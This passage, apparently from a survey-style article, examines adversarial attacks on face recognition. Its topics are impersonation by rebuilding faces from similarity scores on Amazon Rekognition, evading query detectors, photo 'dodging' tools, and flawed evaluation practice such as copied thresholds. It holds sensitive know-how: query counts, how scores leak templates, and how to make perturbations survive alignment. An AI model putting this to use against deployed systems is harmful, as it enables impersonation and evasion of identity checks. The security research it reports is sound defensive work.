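Such a detector might work less well on face recognition than on general images. An office door camera photographs the same employees every morning, so similar queries are normal. The scores may also follow a pattern over time without an attack, for example as somebody walks towards the camera and the picture gets sharper. Only a test on face recognition traffic could show how often this would cause false alarms.

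Byun and colleagues tested an earlier type of detector on faces. It raised an alarm when too many recent queries looked alike, and it caught the standard attack methods between 166 and 192 times per image, close to the maximum of 200. They then varied their queries in ways that disrupted the detector but hardly affected recognition. The detector missed this version on all 100 test images, but the change left in the image was about three times as large as without the evasion.

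Lee and colleagues' detector compares small patches of each image instead of the whole, partly to counter this kind of trick. It is not known whether that would have caught Byun and colleagues' version. No detector of this type addresses surrogate-based tests, in which the attacker sends each image only once, leaving no sequence to find.

Detection also complicates honest testing. If a service blocks an outside tester after 45 queries, the tester learns that the detector works but not how easily somebody could mislead the model behind it. That still matters because the detector would not stop an attacker with a good surrogate model.

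A vendor can also strengthen the model itself by training it on altered photographs. In Yang and colleagues' tests with full access, this raised the maximum change that a typical attack needed from between 0.8 and 1.8 levels to about 10. But accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 91.3%, compared with at least 98% for every standard model in the benchmark. Few operators would accept so many more everyday errors to protect against attacks they may never face.

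### The camera and the liveness check

Nearly all of these tests submit image files, so a vendor can fairly object that they skip part of the product. At a phone or a border gate, the attacker has to stand in front of a camera. A change of one or two levels per colour value is unlikely to survive printing, lighting and a second photograph. Many systems also run a liveness check, which tries to tell a living face from a printed picture or a screen. An attack's success rate with image files therefore can't be taken as its success rate in front of a camera.

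The objection does not apply to products that accept image files. Rekognition's comparison service accepts them, as do police systems that search with a picture from a security camera or a social media page. An outside tester uses such a service just as a customer would.

For systems with a camera, Tong and colleagues propose testing image files with only those digital changes that somebody could make in the real world, such as adding patterned glasses, stickers or face masks. An attacker with a real object faces more constraints than one who edits pixels, so Tong and colleagues expect a system to be at least as robust to the physical attack as it is in the digital test. A system that does poorly in the digital test still needs to be tested with printed objects and real people.

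Protection against one kind of object may not extend to another. A training method that had greatly improved one system's resistance to eyeglass frames failed against patterned face masks.

Accessories also limit what a liveness check can do. Sharif and colleagues' attackers wore their frames on their own faces, so a check for a living person would have no basis for rejecting them unless it also detected the glasses.

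## Whether a stricter threshold stops impersonation

Operators who want fewer false matches raise the threshold. Amazon recommends a threshold of 99 for police searches, and NIST compares some products at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. Such settings keep out nearly all strangers but may still admit someone who constructs an image designed to be accepted.

On Rekognition, a stricter threshold made one published attack much less successful but did not stop an improved version of it. *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) described the original attack, which needs 100 similarity scores per target. It impersonated 27.0% of the targets at a threshold of 80 and 13.9% at 90. When Kim and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 at a threshold of 99, it succeeded in 0.33% of cases, while their own improved version, also with 100 scores per target, succeeded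 in 92.80%.

### Why scores give a face away

Suppose that templates had three numbers instead of 512, and that a target's template is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), which has length 1. The attacker doesn't know this template but can submit three images whose templates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the target and the first image is

0.6 × 1 + 0.64 × 0 + 0.48 × 0 = 0.6

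and the other two scores are 0.64 and 0.48. Together, the three scores are the template. None of the images had to come close to a match, and the attacker could have chosen all three in advance.

With only the first two scores, the attacker knows that the template starts with 0.6 and 0.64. The safest guess for the missing number is 0. The cosine between this guess and the true template is

√(0.6² + 0.64²) = √0.7696 ≈ 0.88

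so the guess passes a threshold of 0.8 and fails one of 0.9. A tester who allowed two queries would conclude that raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 stops the attack. A tester who allowed three would find that no threshold stops it. (Since the template has length 1, the missing number must be 0.48 or −0.48, and an attacker who picked one of these at random would be exactly right half the time. With hundreds of missing numbers, guessing like this doesn't help.)

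Kim and colleagues prove a general version in their 2025 paper on generating adversarial faces. If a template has d numbers and the attacker knows its scores against k perpendicular directions chosen without regard to the target, the squared cosine between the attacker's best guess and the true template averages k/d. The cosine is about √(k/d), which is 0.44 for 100 scores and 512 numbers.

Turning the formula around gives the number of scores needed to reach a threshold τ:

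k = d × τ²

The next table applies this to the ArcFace thresholds that Kim and colleagues measured on CASIA-WebFace.

| FMR | Threshold | Scores needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.142 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.198 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.253 | 33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.310 | 50 |
| 1 in a million | 0.542 | 151 |

These numbers assume perfectly accurate scores and a perfect way to turn the guessed template into a picture, so they are only a rough guide. But they show why the FMR is such a poor measure of resistance to this attack. If templates pointed evenly in all directions, the chance that a stranger reaches the threshold would be at most e^(−dτ²/2), which is e^(−k/2). An operator could then cut this bound to a tenth, and the attacker would need only about five more scores to compensate. Real faces are not spread evenly, and in the table each tenfold reduction costs the attacker 10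 to 17 more scores, except for the last, which costs 101. (The last threshold is the one that wrong identity labels may have inflated.)

By this formula, 100 scores are more than enough at a false match rate of one in 100,000 but too few at one in a million. This is roughly the pattern that made strict thresholds look safe.

### From 300,000 queries to 100

Like Adler, earlier attackers used the scores to improve a picture step by step. In *Darker than Black-Box* (2021), Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues repeatedly tried random face-like changes and kept the best-scoring one. They used 50,000 queries per face, compared with 300,000 for a 2020 method by some of the same researchers. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) gives both 20,000 and 40,000 queries for a later version, apparently because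 each of its roughly 20,000 steps needs two scores. Kim and colleagues also list a 2023 method by Park and colleagues that used 4,000 queries.

The 2024 attack works like the toy case. The attacker submits 100 images chosen in advance and calculates the target's template from the scores. The closed system's templates are hidden, so the attacker does the calculation on a surrogate model. This assumes that well-trained models arrange faces in nearly the same way, so two faces close together on one model are also close together on another. Kim and colleagues checked this assumption on several open models. A separate network then turns the calculated template into a picture.

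The fall in the number of queries is real, but the researchers measured success in different ways:

| Year of method | Queries per face | Reported success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 300,000 | Average cosine of 0.90 on ArcFace |
| 2021 | 50,000 | Average cosine of 0.97 on ArcFace, for colour pictures |
| 2023 | 4,000 | 96.25% at an FMR of one in 1,000 |
| 2024 | 100 | 99.60% at a measured FMR of zero, and 13.9% on Rekognition at 90 |
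| 2025 | 20,000 or 40,000 | 99.78% of test pairs classified correctly, compared with 99.83% for real photographs |

The measured FMR of zero in the 2024 row is less strict than it sounds, because the test used *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), which is too small to show a rate below about one in 1,000. The 2025 row uses the threshold with the best accuracy on ordinary pairs, which is also lenient. However, it requires the constructed picture to match a different photograph of the target from the one that supplied the scores, which is harder.

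An average cosine can set a lower limit on the success rate. No cosine exceeds 1, so if the 2021 pictures averaged 0.97, at most about 7% of them can have fallen below 0.542, the threshold that Kim and colleagues later used for a false match rate of one in a million. More than 90% must therefore have passed that threshold, assuming that the two copies of ArcFace are comparable. Kim and colleagues call their 2026 attack the first to succeed at high-security thresholds. That seems right only for attackers with few queries, because attackers with 50,000 could usually pass a strict threshold on ArcFace in 2021.

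Kim and colleagues also tested older step-by-step methods on an ArcFace model, limiting each to 100 queries. Razzhigaev and colleagues' 2025 method succeeded in 0.49% of cases even at the lenient best-accuracy threshold, and Park and colleagues' method succeeded in 1.22% at an FMR of one in 10,000. Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* described the 2024 attack as thousands of times faster than people had thought possible. The attack does use thousands of times fewer queries than the 2020 method, but it uses 40 times fewer than Park and colleagues' method.

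### Rekognition at 99

The 2025 paper was the first from the group to report substantial success at a threshold of 99, the setting Amazon recommends for police. (Jae Hong Seo of Hanyang University in Seoul co-wrote the 2024, 2025 and 2026 papers.) Kim and colleagues give its headline result as a success rate of up to 13.7%, again with 100 scores per target. That figure comes from FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race. The highest rate was 5.95% on LFW and 41.0% on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

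These rates are hard to compare with those from 2024 because the 2025 attack had a harder goal. A picture counted as a success only if Rekognition matched it to the target and the face also showed a trait the target lacked, such as a male face for a female target. On CelebA-HQ, at a threshold of 99, the attack succeeded for 14.6% of targets when the picture had to look male, but for 41.0% when it had to look white.

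At the default threshold of 80, the same attack succeeded in 91.45% of cases on LFW and 93.87% on FairFace. An operator who had read only this paper could reasonably have concluded that raising the threshold from 80 to 99 stops most impersonation.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues ran the 2024 attack and their new one against the same version of Rekognition. They used the first photograph from each genuine pair in three standard collections as a target, which gave 3,000 targets for LFW. The table shows the percentage of targets that each attack impersonated.

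| Photographs | Attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LFW | 2024 | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
| LFW | 2026 | 99.90% | 99.83% | 92.80% |
| CFP-FP | 2024 | 14.91% | 6.49% | 0.14% |
| CFP-FP | 2026 | 99.87% | 99.84% | 95.24% |
| AgeDB | 2024 | 15.53% | 6.60% | 0.17% |
| AgeDB | 2026 | 100% | 100% | 96.87% |

(The 2024 attack did worse here than in its original publication, perhaps because Amazon had updated Rekognition in between.)

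On LFW, raising the threshold from 80 to 99 reduced the 2024 attack's successes from 634 to 10, but the new attack's successes fell only from 2,997 to 2,784. With thousands of targets, chance can't explain a difference this large. The paper gives no FMR for Rekognition at 99, but for photographs like iBeta's it is probably below the 1.2 in a million that iBeta found at 95. Rekognition therefore accepted more than nine in ten of the constructed faces at a threshold where it would accept perhaps one stranger in a million.

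The 100 queries include only scores against the target. The attacker also needs 4,950 comparisons that don't involve the target, but has to make them only once for all targets. At the price Kim and colleagues give, the 100 scores cost 10 cents.

### Open models at one in a million

Kim and colleagues could measure the FMR on open models, which makes those results easier to interpret. They used an ArcFace model as the surrogate and attacked three other models without knowledge of their internals. At an FMR of one in a million, the new attack succeeded for 32.63% of LFW targets on ViT-KPRPE, 84.93% on SphereFace-R and 89.27% on TopoFR.

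For two of these models, the table shows how success on LFW changed as the FMR became stricter:

| Model | Attack | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-KPRPE | 2024 | 88.93% | 63.97% | 0.57% |
| ViT-KPRPE | 2026 | 99.96% | 99.63% | 32.63% |
| TopoFR | 2024 | 98.83% | 91.57% | 24.13% |
| TopoFR | 2026 | 100% | 100% | 89.27% |

Nearly all the protection comes from the last step, where the threshold on ViT-KPRPE jumps from 0.30 to 0.52. If wrong labels caused the jump, an operator who calibrated on clean data might get much less protection than the right-hand column suggests.

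A threshold this strict also rejects many of the people it should accept. Here are the acceptance rates for genuine pairs and for the new attack at the same one-in-a-million thresholds:

| Model | Photographs | Genuine pairs accepted | Constructed faces accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-KPRPE | LFW | 95.43% | 32.63% |
| ViT-KPRPE | CFP-FP | 53.14% | 37.20% |
| ViT-KPRPE | AgeDB | 32.03% | 50.33% |
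| TopoFR | LFW | 97.23% | 89.27% |
| TopoFR | CFP-FP | 60.11% | 93.09% |
| TopoFR | AgeDB | 58.57% | 93.47% |

In three of the six rows, the system accepts constructed faces more often than the real person. The real person is at a disadvantage because CFP-FP pairs a frontal photograph with a profile and AgeDB pairs photographs taken years apart, while the constructed face only has to match the photograph that supplied the scores. The same disadvantage exists in real systems, where a traveller has aged since the enrolled photograph was taken and an attacker targets that photograph directly.

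### Why the 2024 attack failed at 99

Kim and colleagues trace the failure to three sources of error. The surrogate model arranges faces slightly differently from the closed system, so the scores are not quite right for the attacker's calculation. A hundred scores also leave most of a 512-number template unknown, just as two scores left one number unknown in the toy case. Finally, when the attacker turns the calculated template into a picture, the picture's template differs slightly from the calculated one.

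To measure how much each error mattered, the researchers removed the errors artificially, which is possible only with open models. They first ran the complete 2024 attack against ViT-KPRPE. Then they attacked the surrogate itself, which removes the mismatch between models. Next they skipped the picture and compared the calculated template directly with the target's. Finally they replaced the 100 directions with those along which the templates of real faces vary most.

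| Errors removed | Average cosine with the target |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 |
| Mismatch between models | 0.46 |
| Mismatch and picture error | 0.53 |
| Mismatch and picture error, with the best 100 directions | 0.64 |

An average of 0.33 is just above ViT-KPRPE's threshold for one in 100,000, which is 0.30, and far below its threshold for one in a million, which is 0.52, so the 2024 attack mostly succeeded at the first setting and almost never at the second. With all the improvements in the last row, more than 97% of the calculated templates passed the threshold for one in a million. They were still far from exact, but an attacker only needs a template close enough to the original to pass the threshold.

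A real attacker can't remove these errors completely, but the new attack reduces all of them. The figures for Rekognition at 99 on LFW show what each change contributed:

| Version of the attack | Success at 99 |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 attack | 0.33% |
| With a correction for the mismatch between models | 2.83% |
| With better directions | 46.68% |
| With both | 56.10% |
| With both and a more accurate picture | 92.80% |

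The choice of directions made the biggest difference. The formula √(k/d) applies to directions chosen without regard to faces, but templates of real faces vary more in some directions than in others. A hundred scores along the directions where faces differ most therefore reveal more about a template than a hundred along arbitrary directions.

The last step is surprisingly large, given that Kim and colleagues' measure of how well a picture preserves the template behind it rose only from 0.88 to 0.98. Many of the earlier pictures must have scored just below the threshold, where a small gain turns a failure into a success. A tester who saw only match decisions at a threshold of 99 could not have known this.

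The correction for mismatch helped on Rekognition but not on the open models. On TopoFR, it slightly reduced the 2024 attack's success, from 24.13% to 22.20%. Kim and colleagues suspect that it doesn't capture how the open models differ from the surrogate. They also found that the new attack worked better on TopoFR and SphereFace-R than on the surrogate itself (76.83%), even though the surrogate has no mismatch. They attribute this to templates on those two models lying closer to the 100 directions, which outweighs the mismatch. This fits their measurements, in which the part of a template that the 100 directions missed averaged 0.69 on SphereFace-R and 0.73 on TopoFR, compared with 0.79 on the surrogate.

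### What the low success rate had measured

Kim and colleagues ran both attacks on the same version of Rekognition, with the same targets, thresholds and number of scores, so the rise in success from 0.33% to 92.80% must be due to the change of attack. The 0.33% figure accurately measured the 2024 attack's success, but it understated Rekognition's vulnerability at a threshold of 99 by a factor of about 280.

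On an open model, a tester can roughly estimate how much an attack could improve without needing a stronger one. The experiment in which more than 97% of templates passed did this by removing errors that a future attacker might reduce. It requires access to the model's templates, so an outsider can't run it on Rekognition. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument that a failure to mislead a closed product is weak evidence.

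A strict threshold still makes the attack harder. Kim and colleagues varied the number of scores from 10 to 100. At thresholds of 80 and 90, the attack's success rate on LFW approached 100% with 60 scores. At a threshold of 99, it stayed low until about 50 scores, then rose sharply. An operator who used a threshold of 99 and also blocked accounts after a few failed attempts would have stopped this attack. Without the block, the higher threshold mostly makes the attacker send more images.

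Raising the threshold further is not a promising way to stop impersonation. The idealised attack reached an average cosine of 0.64 with 100 scores, and an attacker who can get more scores can reach a higher one. The system would also reject even more genuine pairs, and Kim and colleagues warned in 2025 that simply raising an existing model's threshold makes the model too inaccurate for practical use.

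### Who can get the scores

Kim and colleagues submitted image files to Amazon's interface and did not attack any customer's system. They acknowledge that printing could distort the faces and that a liveness check might reject them, but argue that the weakness lies in the recognition model, behind the camera. That is a fair description, but it doesn't show that the attack would work at a gate, which they did not test.

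The pictures might also fail if a person checks them, because they measure only 128 by 128 pixels and, according to Kim and colleagues, barely resemble the targets. Rekognition found a face in all of them, but a clerk who compared one with the enrolled photograph would probably notice the difference. Amazon's advice that a person should review police matches may protect better against this attack than its advice to use a threshold of 99. With a different network that produces pictures of 512 by 512 pixels, the attack's success rate at that threshold fell to 53.92%. A higher resolution doesn't by itself make a face look like the target, and Kim and colleagues did not test how people would judge any of the pictures.

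A more basic limit is that the attacker needs similarity scores against the enrolled face. A Rekognition customer can see these scores, but someone trying to log in to the customer's app normally can't. The attack is also most useful to someone who has no photograph of the target to submit, and it is fairly unusual for an attacker to be able to read a hundred precise scores for a person but not find a picture of them.

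Such attackers may still exist. Kim and colleagues point to employees and developers who can read the service's raw responses, and conclude that hiding scores from users is not a fundamental solution. Rekognition's collections contain no photographs, so an employee who can see the scores does not necessarily have the photographs.

The 2025 paper objects that returning only decisions may violate the EU's AI Act and its data protection law, which it interprets as requiring an explanation that companies usually give as a score. This objection is weak because a company can explain a rejection without giving everyone who submits an image a number with several decimals. The paper also suggests adding noise to the scores, but acknowledges that this could make the system less accurate.

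Hiding the scores would stop the attack in the form that Kim and colleagues tested, but an attacker could still reconstruct faces from yes-or-no answers. With enough submissions, the attack in *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* produced pictures that passed more than 98% of the time. The query detectors described earlier may not help much against the 100-score attack, because its images are not small variations of each other.

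### Changing the model instead of the threshold

Two of the three errors depend on the model under attack, so a developer can try to increase them. Kim and colleagues tested two such defences on LFW, using models with the same architecture as TopoFR and SphereFace-R and a false match rate of one in a million.

One defence trains the model to spread templates more evenly, so that 100 scores reveal less about each one. The 100 directions missed 0.83 of an average template, compared with 0.69 to 0.79 for the other models. The attack still succeeded for 41.33% of the targets.

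The other defense, which the group proposed in 2025, trains a model from the start to work at a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold of a finished model leaves the templates where they are and rejects more genuine pairs, but training for a strict threshold moves the templates, ideally so that genuine pairs still pass. This training makes the model arrange faces less like the open models that an attacker would use as surrogates. In 2025, a prototype reduced the success of that year's attack by more than 80%. Against the 2026 attack, success fell to 0.13%, or 4 of the 3,000 targets.

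This is the best evidence that a system can return scores, use a strict threshold and still resist the attack. But Kim and colleagues used the same ArcFace surrogate throughout, leaving a systematic study of surrogates to later work. The defence works largely by making the model differ from that surrogate, and an attacker who trained a surrogate in the same way as the defended model might remove much of the difference. Four successes in 3,000 is also close to the ten that the 2024 attack achieved on Rekognition at a threshold of 99, and it is no better proof of security until somebody has tried an attack designed for the defended model.

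## Whether laboratory results hold for commercial services

Researchers usually measure attack success rates on open models, which are free to query and let them set the threshold. The rates may be very different on a commercial service. Dodging tools are a good test case. They slightly alter a person's photographs before the person posts them, so that face recognition services fail to match the photographs to that person. The user can't choose which service will process the photographs, so a tool that works only on laboratory models is of little use.

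### The case for the tools

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that sits between a user and a social network. The tool finds the face in a photograph and uses a surrogate model to compute a change that moves the face's template away from those of the user's other photographs. It then amplifies the change, which makes it more likely to work on other models, and returns the altered picture. It never queries the real service while computing the change, partly because of the cost and partly because doing so would require sending the service the unaltered face.

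In August 2018, the researchers altered photographs of the actor Matt Damon and submitted them to Microsoft's face recognition service, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. All three stopped recognising him once the change was large enough. With one of the two methods tested, the change had to reach about 4.5 in the study's units on Rekognition, 6 on Microsoft's service and 12 on Face++. The study set Rekognition's threshold to 50, which makes dodging harder than it is at the default of 80.

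Those results come from a single pair of people, with Leonardo DiCaprio as the person Damon should resemble. A broader test used six celebrities in 30 pairings and measured how often the correct name was still among a service's top three candidates:

| Amplification | Face++ | Microsoft | Rekognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8 | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| 5.0 | 54% | 16% | 55% |
| 8.2 | 22% | 6% | 35% |

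In a survey about altered portraits, 40% of respondents did not object to posting at least one of them. But those portraits had amplifications of only 1.4 to 2.4, and at 1.8 the services still usually listed the right person. (The two experiments used different surrogates, so the amplifications are only roughly comparable.)

Huang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, make a similar claim for impersonation. In their scenario, an employee submits to the company's face database an altered photograph that matches both the employee and an outsider. They report that their method succeeds more often than earlier ones on the services of Tencent, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business) and Face++.

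In one example, an outsider's ordinary photograph scored below 15 on Aliyun against three photographs of an employee. An altered version scored 72, 73 and 69, meeting the minimum of 69 that Aliyun recommends for adding a photograph to a person's record. A new photograph of the outsider then scored 70 against the altered one, above Aliyun's default search threshold of 67.87. A search threshold of 71 would have stopped the outsider in this case.

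Huang and colleagues checked their thresholds on ordinary pairs, and each service accepted more than 99% of genuine pairs and almost no impostor pairs. But they aligned the faces in their test photographs and shrank them to 112 by 112 pixels. Their altered faces therefore started out in the layout that a recognition model takes as input, whereas an ordinary photograph must first pass through a front end that puts it in that layout.

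### Thirteen methods and four copied thresholds

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how researchers had tested thirteen photo-protection methods published from 2021 to 2026. They read the evaluation code for the ten methods where it was available. Only the evaluation of TIP-IM, from 2021, found and aligned the face before scoring it, as deployed systems do. Seven evaluations shrank the whole photograph to the model's input size, four cropped it to the box around the face, and one did not document how it prepared the photograph.

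Ten of the thirteen used the same four thresholds, one for each of four standard recognition models. The earliest copy that Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is in code from July 2021 for a method called Adv-Makeup. That code scored photographs of already aligned faces. Later researchers copied the thresholds, sometimes to six decimal places, and applied them to other front ends. No paper in the chain explains where the thresholds came from.

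Copying the thresholds did not make the results comparable. Two papers tested the AMT-GAN method on the same collection at the same stated thresholds, but they reported success rates of 77.0% and 53.3% on the same model.

### The same files through a realistic front end

Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered files twice to measure the effect of the front end. For the first run, they shrank the whole photograph, as most of the surveyed studies did. For the second, they found five facial landmarks, aligned the face and cropped it. They set a separate threshold for each front end to give a false match rate of 1%.

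They used two main attacks. MI-FGSM, a standard method from 2018, allows every pixel the same maximum change. SSM-Attack, which they developed themselves, concentrates the change on the face. They altered each photograph with three of the four standard models as surrogates and scored it on the fourth, rotating the models. They also scored the files on three newer models that no attack had used as a surrogate. The table shows dodging success on a collection of portraits:

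| Attack | Models | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | Four standard models | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| SSM-Attack | Four standard models | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | Three newer models | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| SSM-Attack | Three newer models | 75.5% | 35.1% |

The realistic front end reduced MI-FGSM's success on the standard models by 56% and SSM-Attack's by 7%. However, one surrogate had received images prepared differently from how its developers intended. When Parlayıcı and colleagues regenerated the photographs with the intended preparation for every surrogate, MI-FGSM's loss fell to 36%.

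The result doesn't depend on the researchers' own alignment code. They used InsightFace, a widely used face recognition library, to run the entire process from finding the face to computing the template. On one of the newer models, MI-FGSM's success fell from 41.3% on whole photographs to 3.7% with InsightFace. On another, success was 74.7% for whole photographs, 20.0% for aligned crops and 10.0% for crops to the box around the face. The researchers had predicted that box crops would fall between the other two.

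These tests compare the altered photograph with its own original, whereas a real service usually compares it with other photographs of the person. For 142 people with other photographs available, the researchers counted a dodge as successful only if the altered photograph matched none of those photographs. The realistic front end still lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 27.5 percentage points in this test, less than the 37.5-point drop when they used the original.

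### Why the change stops working

A natural guess is that the crop cuts away the part of the picture that contained the change. To test this, Parlayıcı and colleagues added the elements of the realistic front end one at a time, using 300 photographs. The table gives the effect of each on dodging success, in percentage points:

| Element added | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cropping | −4.7 | −0.4 |
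| Sampling the picture at a different scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotation | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Landmarks taken from the altered photograph | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Most of the loss comes from the sampling. The photographs were 256 pixels wide and the models' input was usually 112, so when the whole photograph is shrunk, each input pixel covers about 2.3 original pixels across. The aligned crop is only about 199 original pixels wide, so each input pixel covers about 1.8.

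Suppose an attack changes a row of pixels by +8, −8, +8, −8 and so on, and the front end shrinks the row by keeping every second pixel. The model receives a change of +8 everywhere if the front end starts with the first pixel, but −8 everywhere, the opposite of what the attacker wanted, if it starts with the second. A smoother change, with long stretches of +8 followed by long stretches of −8, would come out nearly the same either way. Real software usually blends neighbouring pixels, but the result of a finely patterned change can still depend on exactly where the software samples.

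MI-FGSM's changes are fragile in this way. Moving the sampling positions by half a pixel in the shrunken picture cut its success on one model from 66.0% to 10.5%. SSM-Attack's changes are smoother, and the same shift reduced its success by at most 3.5 percentage points on any model. SSM-Attack's drop in success comes mainly from the change of scale.

An attacker can allow for this by including alignment in the calculation of the change. The alignment-aware versions mentioned earlier do so by switching at random between the two front ends. On aligned crops, MI-FGSM's success rate rose from 24.4% to 74.6% and SSM-Attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. About half of SSM-Attack's gain came from varying the scale at random, which requires no knowledge of alignment. LowKey, one of the first dodging tools, took alignment into account in 2021, but later researchers mostly dropped the practice.

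### What a low threshold does to each kind of attack

The copied thresholds are a separate problem. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared 500 unaltered portraits with each other to see what FMR the thresholds really gave:

| Model | Copied threshold | Threshold for an FMR of 1% on whole photographs | FMR of the copied threshold, whole photographs | FMR of the copied threshold, aligned crops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
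| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.202 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.311 | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.483 | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.402 | 5.4% | 0.8% |

The copied thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops but too low for whole photographs. The researchers attribute this to backgrounds and framing, which raise the similarity scores between whole photographs of different people. The portraits had no identity labels, so a few pairs could have shown the same person. But a repeat with 500 labelled people gave a similar result, with FMRs of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photographs and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops.

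Now take an altered photograph with a cosine similarity of 0.35 on MobileFace. At the copied threshold of 0.302 it counts as a match, and at the correct threshold of 0.402 it doesn't. If the aim was impersonation, the copied threshold turns a failure into a success. If the aim was dodging, it turns a success into a failure. The same happens to every score between the two thresholds, so with N altered photographs, a copied threshold t′ and a correct threshold t, the size of the error is

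(number of scores from t′ up to but not including t) / N

This amount is added to the impersonation rate and subtracted from the dodging rate.

When Parlayıcı and colleagues reran two impersonation methods, correcting the thresholds for whole photographs more than halved their success rates, from 30.2% to 14.1% for AMT-GAN and from 31.6% to 14.7% for the newer DiffAM. The DiffAM figures need caution because its developers had reported 75.79%, and the researchers could explain only a small part of the difference.

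With the copied thresholds, AMT-GAN and DiffAM also appeared to succeed less often at impersonation on aligned crops. With corrected thresholds, AMT-GAN's success rate fell by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero, and DiffAM's rose by 8.1 points. The evidence that a realistic front end reduces success is therefore limited to dodging, whereas many of the surveyed papers report impersonation as their main result.

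### A comparison that needs no threshold

The measured loss from the front end depends on the thresholds, so anyone who disagrees with the corrected thresholds could dispute it. MI-FGSM's loss on the standard models is 30.5 points with the corrected thresholds but 19.3 with the copied ones. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore derived a measure in which the thresholds cancel out.

For one altered photograph, let c₁ be its cosine similarity to the original when the front end shrinks the whole photograph, and c₂ its similarity when the front end aligns and crops the face. Let t₁ and t₂ be the corresponding thresholds. The dodging margin is the threshold minus the cosine similarity, so it is positive when the photograph escapes a match. Switching to the realistic front end changes the margin by

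(t₂ − c₂) − (t₁ − c₁) = (t₂ − t₁) + (c₁ − c₂)

An unaltered photograph is identical to its original, so both of its cosines are 1 and its margin changes by t₂ − t₁. That part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves

c₁ − c₂

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.27 and the cosines are 0.22 and 0.33. The margin falls from 0.08 to −0.06, a change of −0.14. The thresholds account for −0.03 of this, and the difference between the cosines, 0.22 − 0.33, accounts for the other −0.11. A negative difference between the cosines means that the altered photograph is more similar to the original when processed by the realistic front end, so the usual test overstated the protection.

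A difference between success rates has another weakness, which is that it shrinks when an attack almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Suppose that the cosines of the altered photographs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, that the threshold is 0.30 for both front ends, and that the realistic one raises every cosine by 0.05:

| Average cosine before | Success before | Success after | Loss in points |
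| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.275 | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| 0.55 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.5 |

Every photograph's similarity score changes by the same amount in all three rows. But only photographs whose scores cross the threshold affect the success rate, and in the first and last rows few scores are close enough to cross it.

Parlayıcı and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the maximum change that MI-FGSM could make:

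| Maximum change in levels | Success on whole photographs | Loss on aligned crops in points | Average of c₁ − c₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3.2% | 2.7 | −0.030 |
| 12 | 25.2% | 11.0 | −0.037 |
| 16 | 59.6% | 22.2 | −0.037 |
| 21 | 84.5% | 20.1 | −0.034 |
| 26 | 93.2% | 10.7 | −0.032 |
| 32 | 96.3% | 5.2 | −0.028 |

The largest loss in points is 8.2 times the smallest, while the average cosine difference varies by a factor of only 1.34. A researcher who tested only the strongest version might conclude that the front end hardly matters.

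The measure also makes the two main attacks easier to compare. In the main experiment, the average difference on the four standard models was −0.109 for MI-FGSM and −0.013 for SSM-Attack. On the three newer models, it was −0.239 and −0.142, respectively. SSM-Attack's small loss of 6.9 points on the standard models was therefore not a good guide to its loss on other models.

MobileFace was the exception among the models. The difference was positive in five of its six combinations of attack and photo collection, so the usual test understated the protection in those cases. The researchers trace about half of this anomaly to MobileFace's unusually high scores for whole photographs of different people, and the rest remains unexplained. They publish the averages with and without MobileFace.

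The cosine difference can't replace success rates, because a shift of 0.1 may change many match decisions or none, depending on the threshold and the photographs. Outsiders also can't calculate it for Rekognition, because the service doesn't report the cosine and customers can't turn off its front end.

### A method that the usual test ranked too low

If a change works best with the front end for which the attacker designed it, a method designed for aligned crops should do badly on whole photographs. TIP-IM is such a method, and Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted before running the test that it would do better with the realistic front end. They compared it with MI-FGSM and two variants, using 300 photographs per model:

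| Method | Whole photograph | Aligned crop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

(These MI-FGSM photographs come from the run with the intended preparation for every surrogate, which is why the rates differ from those given earlier.)

TIP-IM finished last by 42.4 points on whole photographs, but on aligned crops it beat MI-FGSM and came close to TI-FGSM. Its maximum change was smaller, 12 levels instead of 16, though it also had more steps. When the researchers gave all four methods the same limit and number of steps, the cosine difference was still +0.184 for TIP-IM and −0.046 for MI-FGSM.

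A simple discount can't correct the published rates, then. Somebody who reduced all of them by a third, say, would still rank TIP-IM last.

### The check on Face++ and Rekognition

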